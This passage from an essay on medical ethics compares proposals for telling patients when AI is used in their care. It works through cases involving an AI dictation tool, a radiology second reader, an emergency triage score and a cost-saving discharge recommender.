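Two of the criteria are open to objection. A tool that departs from established practice today may be ordinary in five years and still affect patients just as much. Counting the administrative burden can let a hospital tell patients less for its own convenience. Rose's defence is that lengthy consent procedures can interfere with good care and confuse patients. That is true in an emergency department but less persuasive for an operation planned weeks ahead.

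Under Sara Gerke's "proportionate transparency" proposal in Medical Economics, doctors would explain more as AI's influence on treatment grows. The idea is simple, but a doctor can't apply it well unless she knows how much the AI influenced her. Under Mello's approach, before anyone uses a tool, a hospital can assess the harm it might cause and what patients could do about that harm.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 2026) add an intermediate step called assent. The patient agrees or refuses, as they might when a doctor asks to examine them, without a full discussion of risks and alternatives. The researchers based the proposal on interviews with 20 members of patient councils at one US hospital network. Surveyed beforehand, the members agreed on average that all patients should be informed about how AI is used in their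 care (4.48 out of 5), but were neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). They were mostly white and highly educated, so other patients may feel differently.

The table shows what the three main approaches would probably recommend in four cases.

| Case | Harm and ability to act (Mello) | *CHEST* framework (Rose and Shapiro) | Influence on treatment (Gerke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation tool | Ask | Notice | Little explanation |
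| Second reader that agrees with the radiologist | Neither | Neither | Little or no explanation |
| Triage score that delays care | Tell, if the patient can act on it | Notice, or consent if the score alone decides | Detailed explanation |
| Cost-saving tool | Tell, if it adds risk and the patient has another option | Consent if it significantly changes treatment | Depends on how much it changes |

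### A dictation tool

Many doctors now use AI that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms. XY doesn't want this recorded and declines the tool. A medical assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor explains that she relies on the tool and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in but never mentions the drugs.

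The tool plays no part in choosing a treatment, so Gerke and Simon think American informed-consent law probably doesn't require the doctor to disclose it. Laws against secret recording may still require consent. XY can also do a lot with the information, such as refuse the recording, leave out sensitive details, or check the note afterwards, which is why Mello's approach is more demanding here than one based on influence. Her presentation includes a sample consent form for such a tool, and Stein and colleagues would require assent.

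The problem in XY's case was that the doctor offered a choice and then made it hard to refuse, not that the doctor disclosed the recording. XY left without an answer, but if the doctor had recorded the conversation secretly, XY would have revealed the drug use on a recording that XY had specifically refused. Gerke and Simon recommend that clinics have another way to take notes, show patients a short video about the tool, and let them read the finished notes online.

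Like the summary that left out a blood thinner, those notes can affect later treatment. A patient who knows that AI drafted his note has more reason to check it, although Gerke and Simon warn hospitals against making patients feel responsible for catching errors.

### A second reader that agrees

Suppose a radiologist examines a scan, records that it is clear, and then runs an AI system that also finds nothing. The AI changed neither her conclusion nor the patient's care, and the patient could do little with the knowledge that its result matched hers. All three approaches suggest that she needn't mention it. The hospital could describe the system on its website for patients who are curious.

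If she saw the AI's result before she read the scan, she may have looked less carefully, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the scan is clear. Telling the patient that "the AI agreed" could then reassure him more than it should.

Deciding whether to tell the patient about the AI's finding is harder when the AI and the radiologist disagree. If the AI marks a spot that the radiologist considers harmless, Stein and colleagues would not require her to tell the patient, because patients expect clinicians to make the final judgement and doctors already settle conflicts between tests without explaining each one. But a patient who knew about the spot could ask for another opinion or an earlier follow-up scan, so by Mello's second question the case for telling him is stronger than when the AI agrees.

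Suppose the AI flags 90 scans that the radiologist considers clear, and one of them shows an early cancer. Telling all 90 patients might help one and would frighten the other 89. The hospital could instead have a second radiologist check those 90 scans. In Kusterbeck's article, emergency physician Kenneth Iserson similarly suggests having another clinician or a different AI program review disagreements. A second review would probably protect patients better than leaving them to decide whether the radiologist or the software was right.

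### A triage score that delays care

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with stomach pain. Software gives him a low urgency score, and he waits three hours while his appendix gets worse. Informed-consent law fits his case badly because he has not chosen a treatment. In this respect he is an affected person, like the job applicant whose rank kept him from an interview.

The score could do serious harm, and he may be able to prevent it. If a nurse tells him that software helped set his place in the queue and asks him to report any change in the pain, he has a reason to do so and she has a chance to reassess him. Gerke's principle also calls for a fairly full explanation, because the score determined when he would get care.

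Iserson thinks that patients need to know whenever AI is used in clinical decisions, including triage, and that treatment consent forms can usually include this disclosure. A sentence on a form would satisfy many disclosure rules but would probably not help this patient, who needs to know what to do if he gets worse. Formal consent would be impractical in a crowded emergency department, and it would be odd to ask him to accept the risk of a mistaken score as a condition of being seen.

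Some patients can't act on a warning. To discuss liability, Mello describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital's AI scans patients' records every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis. It sends no alert for Mr Park, who has just had surgery and whose vital signs were unusual to begin with. His nurse notices too late that he is deteriorating, and he dies. A notice about the system would not have helped Mr Park once he was severely ill, though a relative who knew about it might have pressed the nurse to look again. He mainly needed the hospital to test the system on patients like him and to make sure nurses kept checking patients themselves.

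### A tool that saves money

Influence may be least adequate as a guide to how much to disclose when an AI tool is meant to save money. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* gives the example of a system that uses data on hospital costs to suggest a course of care. Such a system might recommend sending a patient home two days after an operation, when his doctor would otherwise have kept him for four.

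If going home early is just as safe, he has little to complain about and may be glad to leave. If it adds some risk, Mello's questions favour telling him, provided he can object, stay longer or arrange help at home. The *CHEST* framework would probably require consent if the recommendation significantly changed his care. But neither framework's main criteria cover whose interests the tool serves. A patient might care about this even when the physical risk is small, as the patient in *Moore* cared about his doctor's research interest.

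Gerke's principle has a similar gap. If the doctor gave the recommendation only a little weight, the principle would require only a little explanation. But the doctor and the patient may both be unable to tell how much weight she gave it, particularly if the hospital criticises doctors whose patients stay too long. Whenever she uses the recommendation, it would be safer to disclose that the tool considers cost, even without proof that it changed her mind.

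The coin experiment suggests that this would not be enough. A patient who hears that the hospital saves money by discharging him can't easily work out how much less to trust the advice, and a hospital that has warned him may feel freer to press for an early discharge. He would be better protected if a doctor with no stake in the savings reviewed the recommendation. His own doctor should also tell him that she would normally have kept him for four days, and what could go wrong if he spends the last two at home.
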